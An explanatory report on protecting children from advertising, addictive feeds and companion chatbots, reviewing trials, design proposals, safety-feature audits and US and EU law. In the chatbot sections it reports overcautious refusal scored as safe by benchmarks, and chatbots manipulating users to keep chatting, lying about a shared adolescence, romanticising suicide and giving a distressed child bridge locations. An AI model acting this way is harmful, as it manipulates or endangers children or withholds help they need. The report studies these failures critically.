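The US Federal Trade Commission tried to teach children about advertising with Admongo, an online game for ages 8 to 12. Players find advertisements on buses and websites, analyse them, and then make their own. *Leveling Up to Literacy* (Givens, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 791 children took a 25-question test. Those who had played the game got 79% right and the others got 69%, a difference of two to three questions.

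However, 81% of the children assigned to the game dropped out before finishing the test, compared with 37% of the others, and those who stayed in the game group came from richer families. Adjusting for income and parents' education barely changed the result, but children who stick with an educational game may also be keener or more patient, and the trial did not measure these traits. It also did not record what the children wanted or bought, or how long they remembered what they had learned.

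*Increasing the Advertising Literacy of Primary School Children in Ireland*, by O'Rourke, Miller and Dunne, reports a pilot trial with 324 children aged 8 to 11. Four lessons, on subjects such as advertisers' motives and the difference between a need and a want, improved the children's understanding of selling and persuasion. A larger trial, with 704 children aged 7 to 12, also measured how children coped with advertising afterwards. Its lessons improved their understanding of advertisers' tactics, and the improvement lasted at least three months. But the children whose understanding grew did not use it more against advertisements, and advertising swayed them no less. This is probably the most informative result on such lessons, because the researchers measured both knowledge and response in the same children.

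Other kinds of media lesson show a similar gap. In a 2012 analysis that pooled many of them, cited by O'Rourke and colleagues, the lessons raised knowledge by 1.12 standard deviations but improved behaviour-related outcomes by only 0.23. The average person who took the lessons knew more than about 87% of those who did not, but did better on behaviour than only about 59%.

One reason may be that many children like advertisements. In *Advertising literacy training*, an experiment with children aged 7 to 8 and 10 to 11, a training session improved their understanding of product placement, in which a brand appears inside a programme. The improvement lasted at least a week. But understanding affected whether children would ask for the product only among those who did not much like advertising. Givens cites a 2015 study with the compatible finding that children's resistance to advertising was associated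 with critical feelings about it, but not with understanding its purpose.

### Inoculation

Inoculation takes its name from vaccines. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people who have met a weak version of an argument, along with its refutation, cope better with the full-strength version. More recent researchers have applied this idea to manipulation tactics. In the game *Bad News*, players run a fake news site and win followers by stirring up anger, impersonating experts and inventing conspiracies. The idea is that players who have used a tactic will recognise it later, even in a false story on a different subject. If so, inoculation helps people notice manipulation, which is the first step in resisting it.

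The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden tested a version of the game on 95 pupils at a Dutch secondary school. Those who played it tended to find a fake article less reliable and less persuasive, though the researchers called this evidence preliminary.

Among adults, the effect can fade. In experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, published in 2021, people who had played *Bad News* still rated fake headlines as less reliable three months later if they had been retested at regular intervals. Without the retests, the effect was no longer statistically significant after two months. A school that uses such a game should probably plan to repeat it. These experiments also measured opinions of articles and headlines. Learning to spot a fake expert does not give a teenager practice in dealing with a Snapchat streak or chatbot messages urging her to stay.

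### Checking sources elsewhere

Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar website instead of studying it closely, and search for what others say about the organisation behind it. Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford University call this lateral reading. For example, a pupil who reads a nutrition institute's polished page praising soft drinks may see nothing wrong with the argument, but a search for the institute's name could show within a minute that drinks companies fund it. The method suits young people because it takes much less knowledge than judging the argument.

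Wineburg's team trained teachers in an American school district to give six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading. In a study of 499 high-school students, those who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in matched classes without them. Because the researchers did not assign classes at random, other differences between the classes may explain part of the gain.

A much larger randomised trial suggests that a longer course can have a lasting effect. The political scientists Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan, Simon Chauchard and Florian Sichart worked with a government agency in the Indian state of Bihar to teach a four-month course on health misinformation. The trial covered about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. Pupils who took the course became better at telling true information from false, and still were four months after it ended. The benefit extended to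 political misinformation, and the pupils' parents improved too.

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 people, including adults. Lessons reduced belief in false information by 0.27 standard deviations, improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.76, and reduced sharing of false information by 1.04. Courses with several sessions worked better than single sessions. The result for sharing may not reflect an equally large change in behaviour, because experiments of this kind often ask people what they would share rather than observe what they post.

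Researchers usually measure how well people tell true news from false by subtracting their ratings of false news from their ratings of true news. Altay and Pfänder point out in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* that this mixes skill with a general tendency to believe or doubt. Suppose a pupil accepts 90% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, a gap of 40 points. A lesson makes her warier of everything, and she now accepts 67% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. The gap has grown to 47 points, but under the standard statistical model of such judgements she is no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

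### Appeals to teenagers' own values

The approaches above assume that children want to resist but lack the means. Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa instead assumed that teenagers know junk food is unhealthy but don't care enough to refuse it. Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing* describes their 2019 trial with eighth graders (aged about 13 or 14) at a Texas school. One group read an exposé that portrayed food companies as manipulative adults who hook people on junk food for profit and target small children and the poor. These pupils then drew graffiti on images of food advertisements to turn their messages from false to true. The other group read ordinary health-education material.

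Over the following three months, boys who had read the exposé bought 31% fewer unhealthy drinks and snacks a day in the school cafeteria than boys in the other group. Girls' purchases were about the same in both groups. The exposé also made both boys' and girls' immediate reactions to junk-food marketing more negative.

A fourteen-year-old who follows a health warning gives up something now for a benefit decades away. *Using Motive‐Alignment to Enhance Environmental Education for Youth* argues that distant consequences only weakly motivate adolescents. According to *Wanting to matter and learning to care*, advice about what they should do can also feel condescending, whereas the exposé appeals to their wish for admiration and respect. A boy who turns down crisps because a company tried to trick him is defying adults rather than obeying the school nurse.

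The approach may also avoid the problem that children often know about advertising but don't think of what they know in time. A pupil who has come to find an advertisement distasteful has a weaker craving to begin with, so they don't need to recall a lesson to resist the craving. This would fit Nairn's argument that much marketing works through automatic associations.

It is somewhat awkward for adults to use teenagers' dislike of manipulation to steer what they eat. The exposé is easier to defend than the marketing it attacked because it used true information and gave pupils reasons they could check. A school that exaggerated the companies' misdeeds could not defend itself this way.

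The result for girls is hard to interpret because both lessons may have worked on them, or neither. The researchers suspect that ordinary health education influences girls because it mentions calories, which can trigger pressure to be thin. If so, the exposé would work as well with less risk of shaming.

A later trial was less successful. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) adapted the lesson for 592 Spanish pupils aged 12 to 16. A week later, pupils who took it reported eating more fruit and vegetables, but this gain had shrunk slightly by three months, and they did not report eating less junk food at either point. The trial was not an exact repeat of the Texas one, since its lesson lasted 50 minutes rather than 100 and it relied on pupils' own reports. Its results still make the 31% figure look less secure, particularly as a guide to other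 countries. Asked what made junk food hard to give up, pupils mostly mentioned its taste, their friends and its addictive qualities, none of which an exposé directly changes.

Brian Galla and colleagues applied the idea to social media in two experiments with 2,733 American high-school students. *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) reports that a message about independence and social justice made students more motivated to control their use than a conventional message or no message did. In the second experiment, students who had read it remained more aware of addictive design three months later. The message motivated girls more than boys, and Pittwire (2021), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, adds that girls who read it reported spending less time on social media than girls who read nothing. This is promising, but girls who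 have just become motivated to use their phones less may underestimate how much they use them.

### Prompts at the moment of decision

Another way to help children use what they know is to remind them of it at the right moment. The Nutella experiment described earlier tested warnings given just before the commercial. According to Givens, telling children that the advertisement would try to manipulate them reduced their desire for the product, while telling them that it was commercial did not. Like the Texas exposé, the effective warning gave children something to resent. Sponsorship labels are more like the ineffective warning, which may partly explain why they do so little.

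Other prompts interrupt a habit without mentioning persuasion. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes an experiment with 269 Danes aged 13 to 17, who installed an app that logged social media use on their phones. After two weeks the app began to interrupt them when they opened TikTok, Snapchat or another platform. One group had to say how long they meant to stay, a second had to wait six seconds, and a third had to answer questions about their reasons and feelings, but only every fifth time.

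Over the next four weeks, daily use fell by 31% in the group that planned and by 36% in the group that waited. For a teenager who had used social media three hours a day, that is about an hour less. The group that reflected barely changed. The waiting group opened the apps 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time, so the pause seems to have mainly cut out quick, automatic checks. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a paper on the same experiment, reports that teenagers who were shown a prompt were much more likely to give up before the platform opened.

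Planning most helped teenagers with poor self-control, whose use fell by 36%, compared with 25% among those with good self-control. One would expect the opposite pattern from a lesson, which relies on the pupil to apply it. Teenagers in all the groups remained as satisfied with social media as before, which suggests that they did not value much of the time they gave up.

Every group in the experiment received a prompt. However, use barely changed in the reflection group, so the season or the novelty of being in a study probably did not cause the whole drop. The researchers logged only phone use, so some of the lost time may have moved to laptops, and four weeks is too short to tell whether people get used to a six-second wait.

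Of the trials described here, only the Texas and Danish ones recorded what teenagers actually did. The others relied on tests, ratings, stated intentions or pupils' own accounts.

### Lessons about apps and chatbots

Some researchers now teach children about manipulative design directly. *Mind the Dark* (2025) presents a game developed with five middle-school teachers to help children identify and resist deceptive interfaces. The designers also consulted pupils, who already knew some of the tricks and described streaming services that emailed their parents sad emojis to stop them from cancelling. As with the streak, recognising a trick does not necessarily make it easier to refuse.

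Lessons about AI are newer, and the studies tend to be small. In a 2024 workshop run by Jaemarie Solyst and colleagues, 26 middle-school girls at first trusted ChatGPT too much, then became disillusioned when the researchers showed them its mistakes. This shows that children's trust can change quickly, but becoming more distrustful does not mean a child has learned which answers to trust. Hands-on experience does not necessarily cure overtrust either, as the middle-school pupils who built their own chatbots showed.

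Neither study tested the situation that worries parents most, in which a teenager is attached to a companion chatbot. Teaching these teenagers who profits when they keep chatting might help more than teaching them how language models work, because it would give them a reason to be annoyed with those people. A good trial would record what pupils do when a chatbot asks them not to leave, as well as whether they can explain what a chatbot is.

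### Whose job is it?

Critics object that this teaching shifts responsibility from companies to children. A company can test a feature on millions of users and change it overnight, while a child gets a few lessons a year. Companies have even used children's supposed defences to justify marketing to them. Schools may also lack time for regular lessons. In the Irish trial, teachers named the crowded curriculum as the main obstacle.

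The objection is strong against teaching as a substitute for regulation, because the evidence does not show that lessons protect children well enough to replace it. In *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 70 measures meant to help people aged 10 to 24 use phones and social media more healthily. They found that researchers rarely followed participants for more than six months, and that effects often weakened when they did. They also listed school courses in digital citizenship among the measures that are widely used but still unevaluated.

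But teaching and regulation can go together. The Prudence Trust, the charity that funded the review, argues in the foreword that products should be safe by default, but that regulation takes time and childhood is short. Fegert and Melchior also want minors to learn to use digital services well, with providers keeping primary responsibility for safety. Some lessons may also add to the pressure on companies. Galla said the message to high-school students was that they could push companies to build more humane systems by taking back control of their social media use.

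Regulation could also bring effective measures to children who don't get a good lesson or install an extra app. The Danish pauses reached 269 volunteers, but a platform could give the same six-second wait to every user under 18.

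## How can feeds and chatbots be designed for young users?

Children can be taught to resist influence, but designers can also reduce the pressure on them. One example is the game that offers an extra life with five seconds left on the clock. Its makers could remove the clock, show the price in euros instead of gems, state on the same screen that the company earns money from the purchase, and wait ten seconds before completing it. They could also make "No thanks" as large as "Buy" and leave out the weeping mascot.

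These changes correspond to the steps of resistance described earlier. A plain price and a named seller help the player notice the offer and see its purpose. Removing the clock gives her time to remember what she knows, and the delay helps her hold back. She can also refuse without being made to feel guilty.

Labels have worked poorly with children, even when the children understand them. Delays have worked better. A six-second wait cut Danish teenagers' social media use by 36%. Few trials have tested removing the pressure altogether, but that change should be the most dependable because it requires nothing of the child, so a company that will make only one change should probably choose it.

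### Feeds that do not narrow

The simplest protection against a rabbit hole is a feed that builds no profile of the user. A 13-year-old might see recent posts from accounts she follows, or videos popular with everyone. She would still meet some sad videos, as Amnesty's French accounts did before showing any interest in them, but watching one would not bring more. Her feed would be duller, because personalisation also finds the guitar teachers and bakers she likes. It also wouldn't protect her from her own choices, since a girl who follows twenty dieting accounts will see dieting posts however the feed is ordered.

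One compromise is a feed built on stated preferences, where the user picks subjects or presses a button for more or less of something, and the software ignores how long she watches. The European Commission wants TikTok to work this way. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an extra five seconds on each sad video was enough to fill three-quarters of the feed with them within ten rounds. Those seconds would have no effect here. But many people never press these buttons, and a teenager with an eating disorder may ask for the videos that make her worse.

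A feed for minors therefore also needs a limit on repetition, whatever the user has asked for. If the software in that example allowed at most 10 sad videos in every 100, the feed would hit the limit in the second round and stay there. Such a limit is hard to apply because even careful human reviewers struggle to recognise a sad video. TikTok says it already has one but hasn't said how strict it is.

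Meta accepted some of these ideas in August 2026, when it settled a case brought by American attorneys general while denying any wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes for under-18s in the participating states and territories. They get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and can lift that limit only with a parent's permission. By default, the apps block them from midnight to 6 am, mute most notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes. A prompt appears after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits so teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family.

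Meta's teen settlement makes fewer changes to the feed itself. Personalised recommendations and autoplay stay on unless teenagers or their parents turn them off, so most teenagers will probably keep the feed they have. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, and Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law says it relies too much on parents (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

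The time limit is likely to matter more, since the Commission complained that teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's earlier limits. Meta argues that teenagers who run out of time on one app move to another, and has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable.

### Do the safety features work?

Companies had announced many protections for young users before the settlement. Laura Edelson and colleagues at Northeastern University and New York University used invented accounts of children and adults to test 86 of these protections on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between December 2025 and June 2026. According to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, they tested three situations: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get round a feature, and an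 adult trying to get past the protections on a teenager's account. A feature passed if it did what the company claimed and a child could realistically use it.

Only 35 of the 86 child safety features passed. Of the 51 that failed, nine were missing or never appeared, 34 did not work or were trivially easy to get round, and eight were too hard for a child to find or set up, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. A CNN report published by Egypt Independent gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok.

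Some of the failures were serious. TikTok promises to block minors' searches for material about eating disorders, but it suggested search terms from pro-anorexia communities to a teenager's account. *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, the researchers' summary from the Social Science Research Council, reports that adults' accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction. Instagram advertises a prompt that asks users to reconsider an abusive comment, but the prompt never appeared when one test account bullied another. Many features relied on lists of blocked words, which users could get around by misspelling a word. Only one in three of the tools for curbing compulsive use, such as time limits and break reminders, passed.

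TikTok replied that its own review had confirmed its features work as intended. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervision tools agreed the tools gave them confidence. That figure measures how parents feel, and parents who don't know a filter has failed have no reason to lose confidence in it.

The researchers were not entirely neutral. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* notes that they had support from the Heat Initiative, a non-profit, and that one of them, Arturo Béjar, is a former Meta safety leader who testified in the states' trial against the company. They also counted a missing prompt about rude comments the same as a gap that lets adult strangers reach children. They left out parental controls, and they checked whether features work as described, which doesn't show whether children are better off. But the reported failures are specific enough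 that a company could refute them by showing the features working.

Designers can learn at least as much from the safety measures that work as from those that fail. Instagram makes teenagers' new accounts private by default, and TikTok's version for under-13s has no comments or messages. Edelson concludes that safe defaults work very well and that, for the youngest users, removing a risky service works better than adding safeguards to it. This fits the developmental evidence, since neither measure requires a child to notice, remember or decide anything.

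### Chatbots that act less like people

A chatbot designer's main tool is how the software talks. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a two-day workshop at which people from AI companies, child-safety groups and universities wrote replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous of other friends. The replies all gave the same advice, which was to talk calmly and set a boundary. The restrained version ended by suggesting that the teenager talk to a trusted adult. The friendlier one claimed to have been through the same jealousy "at your age", added "I'm here with you", and asked the teenager to report back so they could plan the next message together.

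The participants consistently judged the friendlier version riskier, though its advice was just as sound. I would be surprised if many parents disagreed.

The chatbot's claim to a shared adolescence is a lie, and asking the teenager to report back draws them towards the chatbot and away from the friend.

The workshop agreed on seven rules for users under 18. A chatbot should not:

- engage in romance or sexual role-play;
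- encourage over-reliance or exclusivity;
- be ambiguous about not being human;
- agree with everything;
- give bold advice when it knows little about the situation;
- handle self-harm without a clear path to human help;
- use tricks that discourage leaving.

Participants did not settle how much warmth to allow, or whether a chatbot may say "I want to help".

The evidence supports the general direction of these rules better than their details. In the experiment on chatbot styles, adolescents found the chatbot that claimed to care to be more human and more trustworthy. Neugnot-Cerioli also cites a four-week experiment by Hannah Kirk and colleagues, in which more relational replies increased adults' attachment and led them to see the chatbot as a companion instead of a tool. But attachment is not necessarily harmful, and a warm reply may keep a frightened child talking long enough to hear about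 a helpline.

A rule that only bans chatbots from pleading with users to stay would be too narrow. In De Freitas's experiment, the reply to a goodbye that kept adults chatting longest was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which is not a plea. A better rule would cover any reply to a goodbye that gives the user a reason to stay, except when the user seems to be in danger. Companies could test for compliance cheaply by having a program say goodbye to their chatbot a thousand times and counting the replies that break the rule.

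### When refusing to answer fails a child

Developers often check a chatbot's safety with a benchmark, a standard set of test messages with rules for scoring the replies. Some recent benchmarks use messages written by a language model playing the role of a child. Many count a refusal as the safe reply, so a chatbot that refused everything would get full marks on a test made up only of risky messages.

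Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*. They argue that simulated children tend to write like adults, and that some benchmarks flag reasonable questions. One benchmark, designed for classrooms, flags a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party, though a teenager at a party may urgently need the answer.

Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with people aged 8 to 18, including social workers and therapists. They based 12 test messages on documented cases of harm to children and collected two real chatbot replies to each. Each practitioner saw two or three of these pairs and said whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off.

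The practitioners repeatedly described refusal as harmful. One said that if a child who has always heard that there is nobody to lean on finally asks for help, they will take a refusal as proof that this is true. Others called refusal dismissive, or irresponsible if the chatbot offered no other source of support.

Answering could be just as bad. When a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, one chatbot supplied them and ignored the age gap. Another gave the locations of high bridges to a child who had just mentioned failing a test. Each sentence of that reply might pass a filter for harmful content, because the danger is visible only in the whole conversation. Some advice assumed the child had a safe home, as when a chatbot told a hungry child to talk to a parent whose addiction might be why there was no food.

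Practitioners preferred replies that asked a question before giving advice, said plainly when something was wrong, and put the most useful contact first. They found many replies too long for children. Wording also mattered, because a girl who doesn't think of her relationship as abusive is unlikely to ring a sexual assault hotline. Several wanted the chatbot to remind children regularly what it is and what it can't know, but one warned that a blunt "I'm not your friend" could make an anxious child worse. Most thought a chatbot should help children connect with people rather than replace those people.

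These are expert opinions about single, invented messages, and the experts sometimes disagreed. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. The study still makes a convincing case that benchmarks should not automatically count a refusal as safe. A chatbot can decline to give dangerous information and still ask what has happened and suggest who could help.

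Better tests exist for some of these problems. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a Google DeepMind method that measures a chatbot's human-like behaviour over several turns of conversation, and its scores match people's impressions of how human the chatbot seems. But *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that most of the protections they discussed were only proposals. Researchers had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether children were safer. The review cites a 2025 test in which even the best moderation system missed about a third of risky exchanges between young people and AI.

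### What AI companies do for under-18s

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that the service suggests a break to teenagers who have been active for 90 minutes within three hours, and that OpenAI has strengthened protections against the chatbot expressing personal feelings for a user. Teenagers or parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. Parents can also switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI applies these settings to users who say they are under 18 and to those its software suspects are under 18, whatever birth date is on the account.

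The ban on expressing feelings follows the workshop's advice, but the break reminder is mild, and the hours of unavailability apply only if someone sets them. The alerts may also be unreliable. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning about deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows that parents can't assume a conversation was safe because they received no alert.

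Cha and colleagues raise a deeper problem with alerts in discussing OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which notifies an adult the user has nominated if the system detects a risk of self-harm. Monitoring by a guardian may invade a young person's privacy, and the guardian may be the person causing the harm. Letting the user choose the contact reduces that danger, though a frightened child may not feel free to choose. Other companies, including Anthropic, set a minimum age for using their chatbots.

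Character.AI, which had claimed its service was safe from age 13, went furthest by ending open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding characters that romanticised suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from seeking human help. Ending the chats removed that danger for users the company correctly identified as minors, but it also took away a tool many teenagers had used to calm down or rehearse difficult conversations.

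The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says that the service is still running, that the company expects to complete a sale by early December, and that it will close the platform if no suitable bid appears. According to Brinsa, one bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and users' chat histories, provided the records can be transferred without asking users again. Teenagers who confided in a character could hardly have foreseen that their chats might be sold this way.

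### Checking a user's age

All these protections depend on knowing which users are young. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, and each method has its own weakness.

Asking users for their birth date is easy, but children can lie. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) reports a survey in which 63.8% of under-13s used social media despite the minimum age. Checking an identity document is more accurate but excludes people without one and creates a record that thieves could steal. Software that estimates age from a face doesn't need a name but cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. If a company estimates age from behaviour, as OpenAI does, users don't have to do anything extra, but the company has to analyse what they do on the service. Meta wants app stores to verify age once and pass it on to every app, which would shift the work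 to Apple and Google.

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, including 1,000 under 16. Its system correctly identifies 90% of the under-16s and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged as under 16 | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 900 | 100 |
| 16 or over | 450 | 8,550 |

The system misses 100 children and wrongly flags 450 older users, so a third of its flags are mistakes. That share rises when fewer users are children. If only 100 of the 10,000 users were under 16, the same system would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so about 85% of its flags would be mistakes.

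The service could let flagged users appeal by showing a document. Only 1,350 people, rather than all 10,000, would then need to consider showing one, which is better for privacy. But the 100 missed children would never face a check, and a 16-year-old without a passport might have no way to appeal. If the service estimated age from faces, many of the 450 wrongly flagged users would probably be in their late teens, because people that age look most like the users the system is trying to find.

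The settlement gives Meta a year to distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy, and King expects the requirement to test how companies handle mistakes. Edelson argues in the Children and Screens podcast that children's accounts should carry their real age even though the protections for teenagers don't fully work. An account with an adult's birth date may get none of these protections.

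### Who should get the protections?

Even with a perfect age check, designers would have to decide what to restrict. A 17-year-old who gets the same settings as a 13-year-old loses more than she gains, since older teenagers reason about as well as adults when they are calm. The loss is greatest on sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and family violence, where a cautious filter may keep answers from the people who most need them. Some practitioners in Cha's study disliked the idea of children relying on chatbots in a crisis but still thought it better than no support.

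*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from a Washington think tank, opposes age verification and blanket bans for chatbots and favours parental controls and targeted safeguards. *Mandate Age Checks on AI Chatbots to Protect Minors* (Koh, 2026), a news analysis in Singapore's *Straits Times*, calls for compulsory age checks. Parental controls avoid collecting everyone's documents, but they work best for children whose parents have time, technical confidence and good intentions. This makes them a useful addition to safe defaults but a poor replacement for them.

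Giving some protections to everyone would avoid much of this dispute. Saha and colleagues note that systems that protect the users least able to protect themselves tend to make everyone safer. In the example above, a protection that applied to all 10,000 users would cover the 100 missed children, and the 450 wrongly flagged adults and older teenagers would lose nothing by it. Adults need some of these protections too, since the "one more thing" line also worked on them.

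The most obvious rules to apply to everyone, without an age check, are bans on features that hardly any user would miss, such as fake deadlines and chatbots that try to keep users from leaving. A company could also turn off autoplay and personalised feeds by default for everyone and let adults switch them on with one tap, though it would probably lose viewing time and advertising income. A compulsory two-hour limit or a ban on romantic role-play would be hard to justify for adults, so those rules would still need an age check.

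## What does the law require of platforms and AI companies?

Companies rarely give up viewing time or sales unless the law makes them. A law that protects young people has to settle whether the government must prove that young people are vulnerable and come to harm, or the company must prove that its service is safe. American regulators faced this problem almost fifty years ago over television commercials.

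### The American proposal of 1978

American children in the 1970s saw at least 20,000 television commercials a year. In April 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices, opened hearings on restricting them. Pertschuk, its chairman at the time, described two of the options in a lecture, *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981). One would have banned all advertising on programmes for children under 8, and another would have kept advertisements for the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay off programmes for under-12s.

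The FTC staff based its argument for the broader ban on child development. According to EBSCO's *FTC Conducts Hearings on Ads Aimed at Children*, the staff report called for an end to commercials for children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. Because a truthful commercial does not deceive anyone in the ordinary sense, the agency argued that advertising to these children was unfair. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The “kid vid” crusade*, pointed out that unfairness had few legal precedents, whereas deception was a well-established but narrower standard.

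The proposal met fierce opposition. Westen (2006), who had run the proceeding, recalled in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that people came to call it the most radical agency initiative ever conceived. Advertisers, toy makers and Kellogg sued. Judge Gesell (1978) barred Pertschuk from the proceeding for having prejudged it, but an appeals court reversed the ruling a year later. A *Washington Post* editorial said the plan would turn the agency into a "great national nanny". In 1980 Congress prohibited the FTC from using the unfairness of advertising to children as grounds for adopting the proposed rules or substantially similar ones.

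When the FTC closed the proceeding in 1981, its staff still concluded that children of six and under trust advertisements indiscriminately and don't understand their bias, but they found no workable remedy. Young children watched many programmes alongside older people, so a ban would either leave out most of what they watched or remove advertising from programmes for everyone. An online service can treat a six-year-old differently from her father if it knows which of them is watching. That removes the staff's practical objection, but it makes age checks much more important.

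The Canadian province of Quebec reached the opposite result from much the same research, differing from the US government mainly over how much doubt the law should tolerate. It banned commercial advertising to children under 13, and a toy company challenged the ban. Canada's Supreme Court upheld it in 1989, relying partly on the FTC staff's final report. The court accepted that the evidence was strongest for the youngest children, but held that legislators could protect more than the most clearly vulnerable group.

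### European consumer and platform law

European Union (EU) consumer law has taken consumers' vulnerability into account since 2005. Courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, but if the trader could foresee that it would distort the choices of a group that is vulnerable because of age, they judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. A court can therefore ask how an ordinary eight-year-old would respond to a four-second countdown, and the child need not have suffered lasting harm. The law also bans outright any direct appeal to children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. *ABC Animals*, whose narrator tells children to ask their parents for "a tiny fee", may break this rule.

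The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, but it would replace these rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the change would let the Commission enforce some of them itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal would prohibit traders from running interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also require influencers to mark every promotion as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Standard wording would help regulators, but the experiments on labels give little reason to think it would change what children want.

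The proposal would also ban advertising based on profiles of minors, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out, so a company that never checks would run little risk of breaching the ban. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the text but think parts need clarification or substantial improvement.

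The Digital Services Act, the basis for the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, requires online platforms that minors can use, except small ones, to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on these measures. They range from making minors' accounts private by default to switching off features that may encourage excessive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a reference when it judges a platform (Agence Europe, *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*).

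The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks other than addictive design. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook, and it has opened proceedings against Snapchat over the protection of minors.

The main weakness of the Digital Services Act is its scope. *Children protection online in the EU* (2025), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, points out that the Act's ban on tracking-based advertising to minors covers only online platforms, and calls for extending it to all traders. Chatbots that run as separate services are a grey area under both EU and British rules, according to MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*.

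### The AI Act's ban on exploiting age

One clause of the EU's AI Act, Article 5(1)(b), seems to deal directly with the manipulation of children. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A regulator has to establish four things:

- the product is an AI system;
- it exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation;
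- its aim or effect is to distort that person's behaviour materially;
- the distortion causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The clause's conditions are easier to meet than those in some definitions of manipulation, because they require neither intent nor harm that has already happened. An AI toy that dared small children to attempt dangerous stunts would probably meet them all.

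A companion chatbot that begs a 13-year-old not to leave is a much harder case. The regulator would have to show that the plea works by exploiting the user's age, but De Freitas and colleagues tested such pleas only on adults, and a tactic that works on everyone is not obviously aimed at youth. A plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute may not be a material distortion. Significant harm is the hardest condition to prove, because any damage would build up over months of conversations and the teenager may have been lonely before they began. Leiser argues in *Deceptive Design and Minors* that these thresholds are too high to catch subtle manipulation that adapts to the user in real time. The research on chatbots and minors supports that view, since it can't yet provide the proof the clause requires.

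### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would mostly avoid the need for such proof. It would cover social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. Its design rules would protect every user unless the provider had established that the user was over 18.

Under Article 9 of the proposal, social media and video platforms could not use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists the text's examples, which include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and features that press users to return regularly or lose a benefit. Snapchat streaks closely fit that last description. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the proposal would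 also ban notifications during sleeping hours, unsolicited contact from strangers, and feeds based on profiling that draw minors into rabbit holes. Platforms would have to let minors reset their recommendations.

The proposal would also bar children under 13 from having their own social media accounts. Children aged 13 and 14 could have a restricted "mini account" that a parent manages, with a limit of an hour a day, and teenagers could open their own accounts at 15.

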